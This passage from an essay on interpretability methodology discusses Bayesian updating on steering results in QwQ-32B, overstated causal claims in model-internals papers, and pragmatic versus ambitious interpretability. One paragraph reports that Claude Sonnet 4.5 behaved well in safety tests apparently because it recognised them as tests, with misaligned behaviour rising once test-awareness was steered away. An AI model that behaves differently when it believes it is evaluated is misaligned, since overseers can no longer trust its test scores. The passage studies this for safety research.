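From 46%, the researcher could go on to any of the results in this table.

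| Next result | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in a second model on the same puzzles | 0.8 | 0.6 | 53% |
| Success on code | 0.7 | 0.15 | 80% |
| Failure on code | 0.3 | 0.85 | 23% |

Success in a second model adds only seven points because it is likely whether or not the claim is true. If re-encoding helps one model with block puzzles, it will probably help a similar model with the same puzzles, even if it helps with nothing else. Success on code is less likely, even if the claim is true, but it would be surprising if the claim were false. The chance of success if the claim is true, divided by the chance if it is false, determines how much the researcher should change their mind. This ratio is 1.3 for the second model and 4.7 for code.

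The researcher's initial estimate matters too. Someone who began at 10% would reach 18% after the puzzles and 51% after a success on code. Two researchers can therefore read the same papers correctly and still disagree, though they will disagree less as evidence comes in from more varied tasks.

The 46% also depends on the effect in QwQ being real, and the steering gains aren't significant after correction for multiple tests. Suppose a study like this one reports a benefit 60% of the time when the effect is real and 30% when it isn't. If the general claim is true, the chance of a positive report is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. If it is false, the chance is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42. Because these chances are so close, a positive report raises confidence in the general claim only from 30% to 36%.

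Unpublished failures have a similar effect, even when every experiment is sound. Suppose researchers try three kinds of puzzle and publish if at least one works. If the results are independent and each puzzle has the original chance of success (0.8 if the claim is true, 0.4 if it is false), the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.99 if the claim is true and 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78 if it is false. A reader who knows only that at least one puzzle worked should therefore be about 35% confident in the claim, not 46%.

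A failure on code would lower the researcher's confidence from 46% to 23%, below the starting point. This assumes the experiment had a good chance of detecting the effect. If the experiment was so small that it would succeed only 35% of the time if the claim were true and 15% of the time if it were false, a failure would lower confidence only to 40%.

The example treats the claim as simply true or false, and this simplification matters more than the choice of numbers. Re-encoding could help with most planning puzzles, some programming and no legal reasoning. A researcher might reasonably be much more confident about the Towers of Hanoi than about contracts, and should keep separate estimates. A failure on code would then lower the estimate for contracts a lot and the estimate for the Towers of Hanoi only a little.

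### Claims that sound stronger than the evidence

A reader who updates on a paper's wording can go wrong even if the experiment is good. To estimate how often this could happen, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers about model internals and placed each on Pearl's ladder twice, once for what the method can show and once for what the words suggest. For example, a probe establishes an association, but they counted "the model encodes X" as a counterfactual claim, two rungs higher.

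Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) could be read as stronger than the method supports. Most of the gaps were one rung, typically where researchers had patched some components and called them "the circuit", implying that there could be no other. The rate was the same inside and outside abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain it. The rate averaged 64% in papers that search for circuits and 35% in applied papers.

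These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation with human oversight, and seven models then repeated it from fixed instructions. Their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, and Opus got 42% the second time. Agreement about the strength of the wording fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The annotation also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues excluded gaps that rested only on conventional phrases, the rate fell to 47%.

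The paper also uses the word "encodes" inconsistently. Its instructions for annotators put the word on the top rung, but its closing checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim on the bottom rung. If specialists in causal language use the word both ways, other researchers probably do too, and a good part of the measured gap may be disagreement about vocabulary.

Joshi and colleagues say that the rate isn't evidence that the findings are wrong. One of the papers they used to calibrate the annotation claims more than its method can show, yet several groups have replicated its results. Before moving from 30% to 46%, a researcher should look at the paper's methods rather than its choice of verb.

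### Judging results by what they are good for

Some researchers would say that this concern with general mechanisms is misplaced. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI and picks a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would make you believe that you had got closer to the goal.

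The team learned this partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the researchers spent much of 2024 making these networks reconstruct activations more accurately, but learned little about whether they were useful. They learned more from a proxy task, which tested their prediction that probes built on such features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data. The prediction was mostly false.

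In a set of safety tests at Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of how the model recognises a test to learn that the original score was misleading.

By this standard, accuracy on disguised block puzzles is a poor proxy for most goals. The pragmatic approach also involves trying simple methods first. QwQ solves 96% of the puzzles in plain wording, so an obvious method is to ask it to work out a glossary, rewrite the puzzle in plain words and then solve it. If that raised accuracy by twenty points, nobody would use steering for a two-point gain. Steering could still be worth doing to learn how the model works, and Nanda's team accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task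 when the aim is understanding. For instance, if re-encoding helps, the vectors should converge earlier in traces that end in a correct plan.

Joshi and colleagues object that the pragmatic view assumes what it is trying to avoid. Success on a proxy task tells you about the real goal only if you can rule out explanations that would produce the same success but fail on the real goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to statements such as "I should lie now", which could do perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. The pragmatic answer is to keep looking for ways in which the proxy and the goal could diverge, and to test on different data. Joshi and colleagues think researchers should also state in advance which assumptions have to hold, so that failures on new data are predictable.

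They are right about the logic, but their advice is hard to follow for open-ended reasoning because nobody can yet list the assumptions under which a result about block puzzles would apply to a contract dispute. Researchers can already test on a different task, and that is how they would find out which assumptions matter.

Barez and colleagues describe a more demanding view, held by supporters of "ambitious" interpretability, that only a complete account of a model can rule out hidden failures. On this view, a narrow result can be valuable as one piece of that account even if it has no use by itself. Barez and colleagues add that analysis this detailed is resource-intensive, and sometimes impossible, for the largest models.

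### Wording the result and choosing the next experiment

Kharlapenko and colleagues state their result more strongly in their abstract than in their conclusion. The abstract says that injecting refined representations "boosts accuracy", while the conclusion says that it "tends to increase accuracy" and calls the findings preliminary. The conclusion's wording is better, but many readers will see only the abstract.

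The checklist from Joshi and colleagues asks researchers to state what they measured, what kind of claim the method supports, which alternatives remain open, what they varied to test robustness, and where the claim stops. Applied to the steering result, it might produce something like this:

Mixing action vectors from late in the trace into an early part of it raised QwQ-32B's average accuracy by up to 1.8 percentage points on four-block Blocksworld puzzles under fourteen namings. The gains are not significant after correction for multiple tests. We do not know whether vectors from early in the trace would work as well. The only other model we tried to steer was QwQ's base model, which broke down on such long texts and did not noticeably improve. We did not try other tasks.

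The easiest next step is to reanalyse the existing steering data with a single test across layers and compare the correct vectors directly with the random ones. This requires no new runs.

After that, the researcher should repeat the Blocksworld steering in QwQ with several times as many puzzles, adding wrongly assigned vectors and vectors from early in the traces. In the invented example, a weak first result left confidence at 36%. A decisive repeat would raise it to 46% if the effect is real and lower it to 13% if it isn't. Skipping the repeat and testing on code could raise confidence further, to 72%, or lower it to 16%, but that experiment needs a new library, reliable hidden tests and more attempts. A failure on code would also be hard to interpret without a confirmed result on Blocksworld.

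If the repeat succeeds, the renamed-library test should come next, before testing more models on the same puzzles. But a researcher who needs to know about one particular model, for example because their company is about to release it, should run the Blocksworld experiment on that model first. A success on code in QwQ wouldn't show that their model uses its vectors at all.
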